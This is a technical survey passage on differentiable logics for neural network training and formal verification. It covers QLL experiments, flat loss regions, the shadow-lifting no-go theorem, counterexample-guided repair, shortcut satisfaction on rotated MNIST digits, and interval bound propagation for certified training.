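| Correct digit | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
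| Opposite faces | Data only | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 88.2% | 5.6% |
| Opposite faces | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 90.3% | 6.5% |
| Opposite faces | Gödel | 83.4% | 85.8% | 2.9% | 86.8% | 10.3% |
| Opposite faces | STL | 82.9% | 41.8% | 10.6% | 85.0% | 4.4% |
| Opposite faces | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 79.4% | 5.9% |

The proved share can be low because the network breaks the rule or because the verifier ran out of time. For DL2 on the clothing/footwear rule, both contribute. The true share of images that satisfy the rule is between 31.0%, if none of the undecided images do, and 67.6%, if all of them do. Even 67.6% is 32 points below the attack result, so the time limit cannot explain the whole gap.

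For Gödel logic on the correct-digit rule, the verifier found a counterexample in 99.6% of cases and left the other 0.4% undecided, so the time limit explains almost none of the failures to prove the rule. The other three fuzzy logics gave nearly the same result on this rule, with attack scores between 92.3% and 94.3%. The verifier proved no cases for them and left at most 0.5% undecided.

The attack found violations of the correct-digit rule in QLL's networks at 32.3% of the test images, whereas the verifier found them at only 24.0% and left 30.0% undecided. Although the two used different samples of images, some of the undecided cases are probably violations that the verifier did not find within 30 seconds.

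QLL gave the highest proved share on three of the rules and tied with STL on the score threshold, but its accuracy was up to about two points lower. On the clothing/footwear rule, its attack result and refuted share agree well. On the dice, however, its networks withstood the attack at 51.5% of images, while the verifier proved the rule at only 14.7%, or ten of the 68 photographs. Even if every undecided case satisfied the rule, the share would be only 20.6%.

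Results also varied greatly across the five runs. On the correct-digit rule, DL2's proved share averaged 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which suggests that one network did much better than the rest. QLL's proved share averaged 46.0% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. A developer who trains one network could get a much better or worse result than the average.

Penalties had more effect on smaller regions. When the researchers halved ε to 0.05 on the clothing/footwear rule, the verifier proved the rule for 85.6% of images after training with DL2 and 99.8% with QLL, compared with 54.0% after training on data alone. Halving ε did not help Gödel logic on the correct-digit rule, which the verifier still proved for none of the images.

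### Why the attack missed so many violations

Each attack score in the table comes from a search that used the network's own training logic. For DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, as with the drone penalties.

Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, illustrate this with the rule f(x) ≤ 5. Suppose f(x) is 4 at the starting point and rises by 3 for every unit of x. The DL2 loss is max(4 − 5, 0) = 0 and its gradient is also 0, so the search does not move. The plain difference f(x) − 5 is −1 and its gradient is 3. A search that follows this gradient increases x and finds a violation once x has risen by more than a third.

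Flinkow and Monahan replaced DL2's max with a smooth version called softplus, log(1 + e^(f(x) − 5)). Its gradient at the starting point is about 0.81, which is smaller than 3, but basic PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient works as well as a large one. The May study's version of QLL keeps the plain difference, which becomes negative when the rule holds.

The researchers also attacked every network with the QLL loss. The next table compares this with the original attack and with random inputs.

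| Rule | Training | Holds on random inputs | Under attack with own loss | Under attack with QLL loss | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear | DL2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% |
| Score threshold | DL2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Correct digit | DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| Correct digit | Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Correct digit | STL | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
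| Opposite faces | DL2 | 93.8% | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% |

For the networks trained with Gödel logic, an attack using the Gödel loss was hardly better than picking inputs at random. The same kind of attack with the more informative QLL loss found violations easily, breaking the rule at 99.7% of images. On the dice, however, the DL2 network still scored 34.1% under the QLL attack, although at most 9.7% of the images could satisfy the rule.

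This also affects comparisons with networks trained on data alone. Those networks have no logic of their own, so the researchers attacked them with the QLL loss. On the correct-digit rule, training with Gödel logic appears to raise the attack score from 0.0% to 94.7%, but when both are attacked with the QLL loss, the score rises only from 0.0% to 0.3%.

A flat loss weakens training as well as testing, because training relies on the same kind of search to find violations. The appendix may contain an extreme case. For a fifth rule, which forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die together, networks trained with Gödel or Łukasiewicz logic have exactly the same accuracy and verification figures, including the standard deviations, as networks trained on data alone. Either the penalty had no effect, or the table contains a copying error.

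The score-threshold rule isolates the effect of the flat region because it is a single comparison. If s is the score of the correct digit, the DL2 loss is max(0.7 − s, 0), while STL and QLL both use 0.7 − s and so had identical results. The verifier proved the rule at 93.4% of MNIST images for STL and QLL, and at 24.2% for DL2. On Fashion-MNIST, with a threshold of 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the figures were 99.0% and 15.2%.

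This improvement may come from the search finding more violations during training. It may also come from the unclipped loss, which continues to fall as s rises above 0.7, so training keeps increasing the score after the rule is satisfied. A larger margin makes violations less likely and gives a verifier's relaxation more room for error. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Avoiding a flat loss does not solve the whole problem either. STL's loss is not flat when the correct-digit rule holds, but the verifier proved no cases of that rule for networks trained with STL. The researchers point out that STL's gradient often points in a different direction from the gradient of the exact maximum, and suggest this as an explanation.

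### Two figures for the clothing/footwear rule

The paper's introduction gives QLL's proved share on the clothing/footwear rule as 97.4%, whereas its main results table gives 87.2%. The two figures come from different settings of a parameter p. QLL combines the losses a and b of two conditions joined by "and" into a soft maximum:

(1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

Suppose a = 0.2, which violates the first condition, and b = −0.5, which satisfies the second. The exact maximum is 0.2. The soft maximum is about 0.60 for p = 1 and 0.21 for p = 5, so a larger p gives a closer approximation.

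| p | Accuracy | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 88.0% | 10.4% |

The main table uses p = 5 for all four rules, and the introduction reports the best of the four settings. With five runs and standard deviations of about 12 points for every setting except p = 1, part of the difference could be chance. The choice of p hardly affects the comparison with other logics on this rule, because DL2 reached 31.0% and the best STL setting reached 28.4%.

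But the claim that QLL "consistently performs better than any other differentiable logic" is too strong. QLL ties with STL on the score threshold. On the rule against predicting two opposite faces, the four QLL settings range from 69.7% to 82.9% and the four STL settings from 71.5% to 82.4%.

Flinkow and Monahan had reported better results for that rule in March 2026. They trained with an early version of the new logic, and the verifier then proved the rule for all the dice images at ε = 4/255 and for 91.2% of them when the region was four times as wide. Accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 85.8% for training on data alone. These percentages are consistent with a single network tested on 68 images, so the May averages may be lower partly because they cover more runs.

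### Shadow-lifting and the no-go theorem

A logical loss can give too little information because of flat regions or because a rule has several parts. Suppose the correct digit scores 2 and two wrong digits each score 5, so two comparisons fail by 3. If training lowers one wrong score to 4, the network has improved, but its largest violation is still 3, so a logic that uses only the worst part gives the same loss.

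Varnai and Dimarogonas studied robots that learn by trying small changes and keeping those that increase a reward. If the reward is the minimum of several terms, improving one term may leave the reward unchanged. They call this the shadowing problem. To address it, they proposed a property called shadow-lifting, which requires that when all the terms are equal and nonzero, a small increase in any one of them increases the combined value.

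This requirement conflicts with two ordinary laws of logic. Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as "A". Associativity means that the grouping of conditions doesn't matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas give a short example of the conflict, in which higher values are better. Take the values 1, 1 and 1.1:

1. By associativity, combine the two 1s first. By idempotence, the result is 1, which leaves 1 and 1.1.
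2. Now take 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and combine the two values of 1.1 first. This also leaves 1 and 1.1.
3. The two sets must therefore have the same combined value.

But the second set is the first with one value raised from 1 to 1.1, so shadow-lifting requires the second set's combined value to be higher, at least when the increase is small enough. This is the argument behind the theorem mentioned earlier, that no logic can have all three properties, which *Quantitative Linear Logic* calls a no-go theorem.

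Each logic has to give up at least one of idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Gödel's minimum is idempotent and associative but does not lift shadows. DL2's sum is not idempotent, and STL's conjunction is not associative. QLL is not idempotent either, but repeating a condition adds only log(2)/p to its loss, about 0.14 for p = 5. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) compared six earlier logics on these and other properties and found that none had all of them.

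The experiments are weak evidence for the value of shadow-lifting, although the QLL paper says they confirm it because the fuzzy logics did worst. Product logic lifts shadows, but the verifier proved nothing on the correct-digit rule for networks trained with either it or Gödel logic. DL2 also lifts shadows, yet it performed far worse than QLL on the score-threshold rule, which has only one condition and so nothing to shadow. The paper acknowledges that the range of values each logic uses may account for some of the differences. The flat region better explains the results on the score-threshold rule.

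### A low loss is not a proof

Researchers have proved several theorems about how these logics translate a rule into a number. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It corrects errors in earlier work and proves that DL2 and STL are sound for formulas without negation, meaning that such a formula is true if its value is the one that stands for "true". *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) adds rules of inference for DL2 and a restricted form of STL. These results make it safer to generate a loss automatically from a written rule, but like the DL2 theorem described earlier, they don't cover a whole region of inputs.

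QLL also has a soundness theorem, but it applies to the exact maximum and minimum, and training uses soft versions. The soft maximum is never below the exact one, so for conditions joined by "and", a loss of zero or less still means that every condition holds at that input. For "or", QLL uses a soft minimum, which can be lower than the exact one. If conditions A and B are both violated by 0.1 and p = 5, the loss for "A or B" is 0.1 − log(2)/5 ≈ −0.04. A negative loss should mean that at least one condition holds, but neither does. The opposite-faces rule contains several "or" conditions.

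The researchers acknowledge that they "do not prove rigorous *bounds*" linking the loss at test time to satisfaction of the exact rule. They would like such a bound because evaluating a loss takes much less compute than running a verifier. The bound would have to cover the soft approximations and every input between those the attack visited.

### A robot car on a Lego road

The verifier returned many proofs and refutations in the QLL study, but an earlier experiment produced neither. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to steer a small robot car along a track of Lego road plates. They took 385 photographs with the car's camera and marked the centre of the path in each. The network takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns the two coordinates of the centre. It has about 234,000 parameters.

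The rule was local robustness, which limits how far either coordinate may move when the pixels change slightly. Bukhari and colleagues trained one network on the data alone and a second with a Gödel-logic penalty for breaking the rule. In their tests, the second network satisfied the rule far more often and made better predictions on images altered by an attack.

They then tried to verify both networks. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, was unsuitable without modification for a network that returns coordinates instead of a class. They tried four others through a common interface. ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds, Reluplex and BaB did not support some of the network's operations, and nnenum stopped with an error.

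A sixth tool, NNV, computed ranges that contain every possible output for one test image. They are shown here in pixels.

| Largest change to a pixel | Training | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Data only | 9–107 | 19–97 |
| 0.001 | With the penalty | 8–107 | 15–97 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1–112 | 1–112 |

Even for a change of 0.001, the ranges cover most of the image, and for 0.01 they cover all of it. The penalty-trained network has slightly wider ranges than the other. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but this doesn't follow, because the ranges come from a relaxation and may be much wider than the true ones. The experiment therefore neither proved nor refuted the rule for either network.

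Bukhari and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the network's max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, and its final tanh function, which squeezes the outputs into a fixed range. Many verifiers handle these poorly or not at all. A penalty cannot fix this, so developers who want a proof have to choose a suitable architecture before training.

### Training, verifying and retraining

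Researchers who use penalties, who generally do not claim that a penalty is a proof, argue that it makes a later proof more likely as part of a cycle in which developers train the network with a penalty, run a verifier, add any counterexamples to the training data, and train again. The QLL results support the first part of this argument. The penalty raised the proved share from 19.0% to 87.2% on the clothing/footwear rule and from zero to 46.0% on the correct-digit rule.

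Attacks can reduce the computation the cycle needs. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues recommend tuning the training by how often the constraint holds under attack, then confirming the result with a verifier. The QLL study shows that attack scores can mislead. A developer who chose a logic for the correct-digit rule by each one's score under its own attack would prefer Gödel, at 94.7%, to QLL, at 67.7%. However, the verifier proved the rule at 0.0% of images for Gödel and 46.0% for QLL. Using the same strong attack for every network would have avoided this mistake.

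These experiments give less support to the second part of the argument, retraining. Bukhari and colleagues did not retrain their network after verification, and the QLL results cover a single round of training and verification. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied the cycle of repair and verification mathematically in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. In their version, each repair finds weights that satisfy the rule at every counterexample found so far while keeping the network as good as possible at its task. A complete verifier then searches for a new counterexample. The cycle ends when none exists, which proves the rule for the final network.

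The cycle of verification and repair may never end. Suppose a model has one trainable number, w, which the developers want to be as small as possible, and the rule is that w − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The rule holds only if w is at least 1. Training starts at w = 0, the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.5, and the repair sets w to 0.5. If the verifier always returns the point halfway between w and 1, the next values of w are 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and w never reaches 1. If it returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, a single repair is enough. Requiring a margin of 0.01 at every counterexample would also end the cycle, because each repair would then raise w by at least 0.01.

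Boetius and colleagues proved that the cycle always ends for linear models and single ReLU nodes if the verifier returns the worst counterexample. They also proved that it can continue forever if the verifier may return any counterexample, or if a ReLU network has to satisfy a rule on an unbounded region. They could not settle the question for the most common case, a ReLU network and a bounded region, which includes image robustness and the aircraft rules.

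In practice, the choice of counterexample mattered less than the theory suggests. Boetius and colleagues repaired aircraft networks and an MNIST network. Repairs were consistently faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one. Searching for the worst often took fewer rounds, but each round was usually so much slower that the whole repair took longer. Using attacks to find some of the counterexamples could save further time.

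The verifier may also run out of time on an image, leaving developers with neither a proof nor a counterexample to train on. With QLL, this happened for 12.0% of images on the clothing/footwear rule and 30.0% on the correct-digit rule. Developers can allow more time or train for a larger margin, but neither is certain to work. Retraining also changes the weights, so they have to repeat every earlier proof. The QLL researchers needed almost nine days of computing for one round of verification on their small networks, with about 100 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At the same rate, covering all 10,000 test images would probably take more than a year.

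If the cycle does end, the guarantee comes from the verifier's last run and covers only the regions it examined. Developers who retrain on counterexamples from a set of test images can no longer use the proved share of that set to estimate how the network will perform on new images. They need a separate set for that.

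## Digit classifiers that satisfy a rule without learning it

A verifier checks a rule exactly as written. If a network can satisfy the rule in a way the developers did not intend, training may produce that solution, and a proof that the network satisfies the rule will not reveal the problem.

A network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" without learning it, because the rule is true whenever P is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In the aircraft and drone rules, P describes the input, which training cannot change. But when P describes one of the network's own outputs, training can make P false instead of making Q true. Li, Liu and colleagues call this shortcut satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024).

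A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. In one experiment, researchers removed the labels from all the sixes in MNIST and gave the network a rule instead: if it reads the turned image as a 9 (P), it must read the original as a 6 (Q). They hoped the network would learn to recognise sixes from this rule. However, a network that never reads a turned six as a 9 also satisfies the rule on every six, even if it recognises none of them.

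### Lowering P instead of raising Q

The gradients show why training often takes the second route. Let a be the probability that the network gives to "9" for the turned image, and c the probability that it gives to "6" for the original. In product logic, one of the fuzzy logics described earlier, "if P then Q" has the degree of truth

1 − a + a·c.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows that the rule's degree of truth rises at a rate of a as c increases, and at a rate of 1 − c as a decreases. If a = 0.9 and c = 0.05, P is likely and Q is not, and the rule's degree of truth is only 0.145. Lowering P improves it at a rate of 0.95, which is almost the same as the rate of 0.9 from raising Q.

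But training adjusts the probabilities only indirectly. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near zero.

| | P: turned image is a 9 | Q: original is a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Slope of the truth with respect to the probability | −0.95 | 0.9 |
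| Slope of the probability with respect to its score | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| Slope of the truth with respect to the score | −0.086 | 0.043 |

The gradient therefore lowers the score for P twice as strongly as it raises the score for Q. The general ratio is (1 − a)/c. If c were 0.001 instead, the ratio would be 100, and c is likely to be tiny for a class without labels, because every labelled image trains the network not to output "6". But if the network gave the 9 a probability of 99.9% and c were still 0.05, the gradient would raise Q's score 50 times as strongly as it lowered P's.

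The shortcut also reinforces itself, because the slope for Q's probability is a, which shrinks as P becomes less likely. Once a reaches zero, the rule no longer affects what the network learns about sixes. DL2 has the same weakness, because its penalty for "not P, or Q" is a(1 − c), which equals one minus the degree of truth above.

Lowering P is often correct, so preventing training from lowering it is not a good solution. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that all ravens are black. If a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black, the raven label is more likely to be wrong than the colour, because most objects that are not black are not ravens.

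They tested this on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". With the product implication, only 9% of the gradient went towards raising Q. Of that part, 73% was in the right direction, compared with 98% of the part that lowered P. This implication gave 96.3% accuracy, against 95.2% for training on the labels alone. An implication that never lowers P reached only 90.5%. One with the same slope for Q, but also an equal and opposite slope for P, reached 96.0%.

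Van Krieken and colleagues also designed "sigmoidal" implications, which reduce the gradient where the rule already holds so that the many easy cases do not dominate training. Classifiers trained with these implications reached 97.3% using plain gradient descent. However, the implications still treat lowering P and raising Q symmetrically, so they do not remove the shortcut.

### Learning how to satisfy the rule

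Li and colleagues tried to avoid the shortcut by giving each part of a rule its own trainable weight. For "not P, or Q", the cost is

τ × (cost of "not P") + (1 − τ) × (cost of Q),

where τ is between 0 and 1 and training adjusts it to reduce the total. For "and", training adjusts the weights to increase the total, which puts more weight on the part that the network violates most. If τ starts at 0.5, Q keeps half of the weight even when P is already unlikely. With a product, the gradient for Q would have disappeared.

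They also replaced the hand-chosen balance between the data loss and the rule loss with one set during training. Their method estimates the spread of the rule loss and divides the squared rule loss by twice the square of that spread. Their update sets the squared spread equal to the average rule loss, so the squared rule loss has a coefficient of 1 when the average is 0.5 and 10 when the average has fallen to 0.05.

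Three theorems support the method:

- Once the weights have settled, the cost at a data point is zero exactly when the rule holds at that point.
- If one rule implies another, its cost is never lower than the other's.
- Under certain assumptions, training approaches a point where the gradient is small.

None of these covers inputs outside the training data or excludes the shortcut. When the weights settle, the cost of "not P, or Q" is the smaller of the two costs, which is zero if P is false. The weights can move towards the shortcut. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.05, "not P" costs 0.9 and Q costs 0.95, so reducing the total shifts weight to "not P". Whether the network learns to recognise sixes depends on how training proceeds, which only an experiment can show.

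In their experiment it did learn. The table gives averages over five runs, and its last three columns cover only sixes. They tested the MNIST-trained networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits.

| Test set | Training | Accuracy | Rule holds | Turned six not read as 9 | Six read as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Labels only | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
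| MNIST | Trainable weights | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| USPS | DL2 | 69.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| USPS | Trainable weights | 80.2% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 75.2% |

On USPS, both networks satisfied the rule for 98.8% of sixes, but the DL2 network recognised none of them and the other recognised three quarters. Measured only by how often they satisfied the rule, the two networks would have seemed equally good.

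About a tenth of the MNIST test images are sixes, so a network that never answers "6" can reach an overall accuracy of at most about 90%. The DL2 network reached 89.3%, which means it must still have recognised nearly all the genuine nines. It had learned to distinguish them from upside-down sixes, which is probably harder than the task its developers wanted it to learn.

### The 2026 comparison

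*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, July 2026) repeated the experiment with more methods and added a version in which 9 was the missing digit. Each training example combined a labelled image of another digit, an unlabelled image of the missing digit, and the same image rotated by 180 degrees. This helps the methods considerably, because to collect unlabelled images that are all sixes, somebody has to know which images are sixes, and that is almost the same as labelling them.

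The paper compared its own method, which encodes the rule as a matrix, with six others. DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog combine networks with probabilistic logic programs, and DeepStochLog writes the program as a grammar. Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic, NeurASP computes gradients with a logic solver, and Semantic Loss penalises the network when its outputs make the rule improbable. The sixth is Li and colleagues' method, run from their published code. All the networks had the same basic architecture, and the MNIST results are averages over ten runs.

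| Training | Accuracy (no labels for 6) | Turned six not read as 9 | Six read as 6 | Accuracy (no labels for 9) | Turned nine not read as 6 | Nine read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 87.3% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
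| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Trainable weights | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Matrix encoding | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 65.6% |

The paper does not report how often the whole rule held, but the results for its two parts put bounds on the figure. The network trained with Semantic Loss satisfied the rule for every test six because it never classified a turned six as a 9, yet it recognised no sixes. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of the sixes and satisfied the rule for at least that many. Training with Semantic Loss also reduced overall accuracy by 12 points compared with training on labels alone, so it must have made the network worse at other digits too.

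The method with trainable weights recognised 97.7% of sixes in Li and colleagues' original experiment and none in Takemura and Inoue's rerun. Takemura and Inoue do not explain the difference, but they trained for five passes through 10,000 examples, whereas Li and colleagues trained for 60 passes, and the weights may need longer to settle. The rerun shows that the method can fail under a different training schedule, not that the original result was wrong.

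Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. They argue that each statement has to be close to true or false, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But their formula does not require this. For the rotation rule, it measures the violation as max(0, a − c), which is zero whenever a is at most c, including when both are zero. Its slopes for a and c are equal in size, so it does not favour Q.

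The matrix results suggest that training took both routes. The share of turned sixes not read as 9 rose from 33.0% with training on labels alone to 77.7%, and the share of sixes recognised rose from zero to 92.3%. NeurASP has the same direct link but recognised no sixes. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the link alone is not enough and suggest that how a method optimises also matters.

The form of the rule may also matter. The DeepStochLog program in the paper's appendix turns a rotated 9 directly into a 6, while the DeepProbLog program lists "the original is a 6" as one of ten acceptable alternatives. Success on MNIST did not fully carry over to USPS, where DeepStochLog recognised 56.6% of sixes and 10.7% of nines, and the matrix encoding 42.4% and 19.4%.

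### Adding rules to exclude the wrong answer

Developers can also discourage shortcuts by adding rules. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue trained networks on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. The sums were 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can get all four sums right while reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, because 3 + 2 is also 5 and 3 + 3 is also 6.

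Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 excludes every wrong reading of the digits, because the first sum fixes 0, the new one then fixes 2, and the others fix the remaining digits. With the new sum, NeurASP's accuracy on the digits 0 to 4 rose from 41.1% to 97.4%, but the matrix encoding's rose only from 41.1% to 68.3%. The matrix encoding needed two more sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, to reach 99.5%. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% throughout, about the level of guessing.

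NeurASP improved to 97.4% when the researchers listed every valid pair of digits, but stayed at 41.1% when they used a compact rule that added the two digits. Training can therefore miss the right answer even when the rules permit no other.

### Which failure a verifier would detect

The first of two different failures in these experiments is that a network breaks its rule on new inputs. Li and colleagues' DL2 network broke its rule on 8.7% of the MNIST test sixes, classifying the rotated image as a 9 but the original as something other than a 6. A complete verifier would detect this failure, given enough time and a region that includes such an image. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only reverses the order of its pixels, so the verifier can check the rule using two copies of the network, as it would for a monotonicity rule.

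The second failure is a network that satisfies the rule while misclassifying the digit, as the network trained with Semantic Loss did on the test sixes. A verifier checking the rotation rule would not detect this. If the network never classifies a rotated image in the region as a 9, the rule holds there, and the verifier would correctly prove it.

To find the second failure, developers have to check a different statement. They could use the verifier to check whether the robustness rule holds around known sixes. If the network never outputs "6", each unchanged image is already a counterexample. An ordinary accuracy test on labelled sixes would reveal the same failure with much less computation. Both checks need labelled sixes, though far fewer than training would.

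Developers could also use the verifier, without labels, to try to prove that the network never classifies a turned image in the region as a 9. If the proof succeeds, P is false throughout the region and the rule holds there vacuously. That justifies a closer look, but it does not prove that the network misclassifies the digit. When 9 was the missing digit, DeepStochLog made P false for 99.0% of the test nines and still recognised 96.2% of them.

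## Adversarial and certified training on the same image benchmarks

The rule for robust classification rules out the shortcut used with the rotated digits, because it specifies the correct class and its region is a fixed cube around an image. A network can satisfy it only by classifying every image in the cube correctly. Researchers have developed many training methods for this rule, but for years they compared them using different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained eight of the main methods on the same network architecture and tuned each one.

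Their results show that a network can withstand an attack on images for which the verifier cannot prove the rule. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a network trained with an adversarial method called EDAC withstood the attack on 98.95% of test images, but the verifier proved the rule for almost none. A network trained with a certified method called TAPS withstood the attack on 98.58% of images, and the verifier proved the rule for 98.52%.

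### The two objectives

In symbols, the ideal objective that adversarial and certified training both approximate is to choose the weights that minimise

average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

Here y is the correct class, L is the cross-entropy loss and δ is a change to the image. Adversarial training replaces the maximum with the loss at the δ that PGD finds. The original form of certified training replaces it with an upper bound from a relaxation.

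To get that bound, it helps to write the cross-entropy in terms of the scores s that the network gives to the classes:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), where the sum covers every class i other than y.

The loss depends only on the differences sᵢ − s_y and increases with each. If uᵢ is an upper bound on sᵢ − s_y over the whole region, the worst-case loss is at most ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)). If every uᵢ is negative, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region, which proves that the rule holds there. For example, with three classes and bounds of −2 and −1, the worst-case loss is at most ln(1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.41.

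### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any method for finding these bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes each node's interval by its centre c and radius r. At the input, the centres are the image's pixel values and every radius is ε.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. The new centres and radii are

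c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction raises the output. Suppose a node computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is 0.5 ± 0.1 and x₂ is 0.2 ± 0.1. Its centre is 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its value lies between 0.9 and 1.9.

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval:

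[c − r, c + r] becomes [max(0, c − r), max(0, c + r)].

An interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3, with a new centre and radius of 1.5.

At the last layer, IBP can bound the differences sᵢ − s_y directly by subtracting the weights for the correct class from those for each incorrect class. This gives tighter bounds than computing an interval for every score and then subtracting. Suppose the correct score is h and another score is h − 1, with h between 0 and 5. Separate intervals would allow the other score to be 4 higher than the correct one, although it is always 1 lower.

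### A constant function that IBP cannot bound tightly

Each of these steps is exact for a single node whose inputs can vary independently. Errors arise because the nodes in a hidden layer all depend on the same inputs, and IBP ignores this. A small example is

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1.

Both terms are non-negative on this range, so f(x) = x + (1 − x) = 1 for every input. IBP starts with a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, so x and 1 − x each get the interval [0, 1], which ReLU leaves unchanged. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. The lower bound of 0 would require x and 1 − x to both be zero, which is impossible, but the intervals do not capture that both values depend on the same x. IBP therefore cannot prove that f(x) ≥ 0.5.

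Splitting the input range in half fixes this. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term lies in [0, 0.5] and the second in [0.5, 1], so their sum lies in [0.5, 1.5]. On the other half, the two terms swap intervals, so the sum has the same bounds. This proves that f(x) ≥ 0.5 on the whole range.

Proving a stronger lower bound takes more pieces. With n equal pieces, IBP gives the bounds [1 − 1/n, 1 + 1/n] on each, so proving f(x) ≥ 0.9 takes ten pieces. No finite number of pieces is enough to prove f(x) ≥ 1, although that bound is true. Splitting the input is also impractical for images, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶.

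Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on the ReLU nodes instead, as Reluplex does. The usual method, which De Palma calls "branch and bound", is to compute bounds, split the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeat. These verifiers also use relaxations that track how each node depends on the input. In the example, such a relaxation needs no split, because both nodes are active throughout and the two occurrences of x cancel.

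Loose intervals also affect training. Mao, Müller and colleagues describe a two-class network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, so the network is robust. The IBP bound only guarantees that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the correct one. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁰·³) ≈ 0.55, while the IBP loss is ln(1 + e⁰·⁶) ≈ 1.04. Certified training would keep changing this network even though it already satisfies the rule.

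Much of that change makes the intervals tighter. For networks without ReLU, Mao and colleagues showed that IBP is exact if and only if, for every input and output, the products of the weights along the routes between them never have opposite signs. In the example above, the two routes from x have products of +1 and −1. They cancel in the real function, but IBP adds their sizes.

This condition limits what a network can compute. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, developers could freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training also pushes ReLU networks close to this condition, which helps explain why IBP-trained networks classify ordinary images less accurately. Tighter relaxations restrict the weights less, but training with them usually produces worse networks because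 their losses are harder to minimise.

### Combining attacks with bounds

Recent methods reduce this restriction by using IBP for only part of the loss. CTBench includes three main versions.

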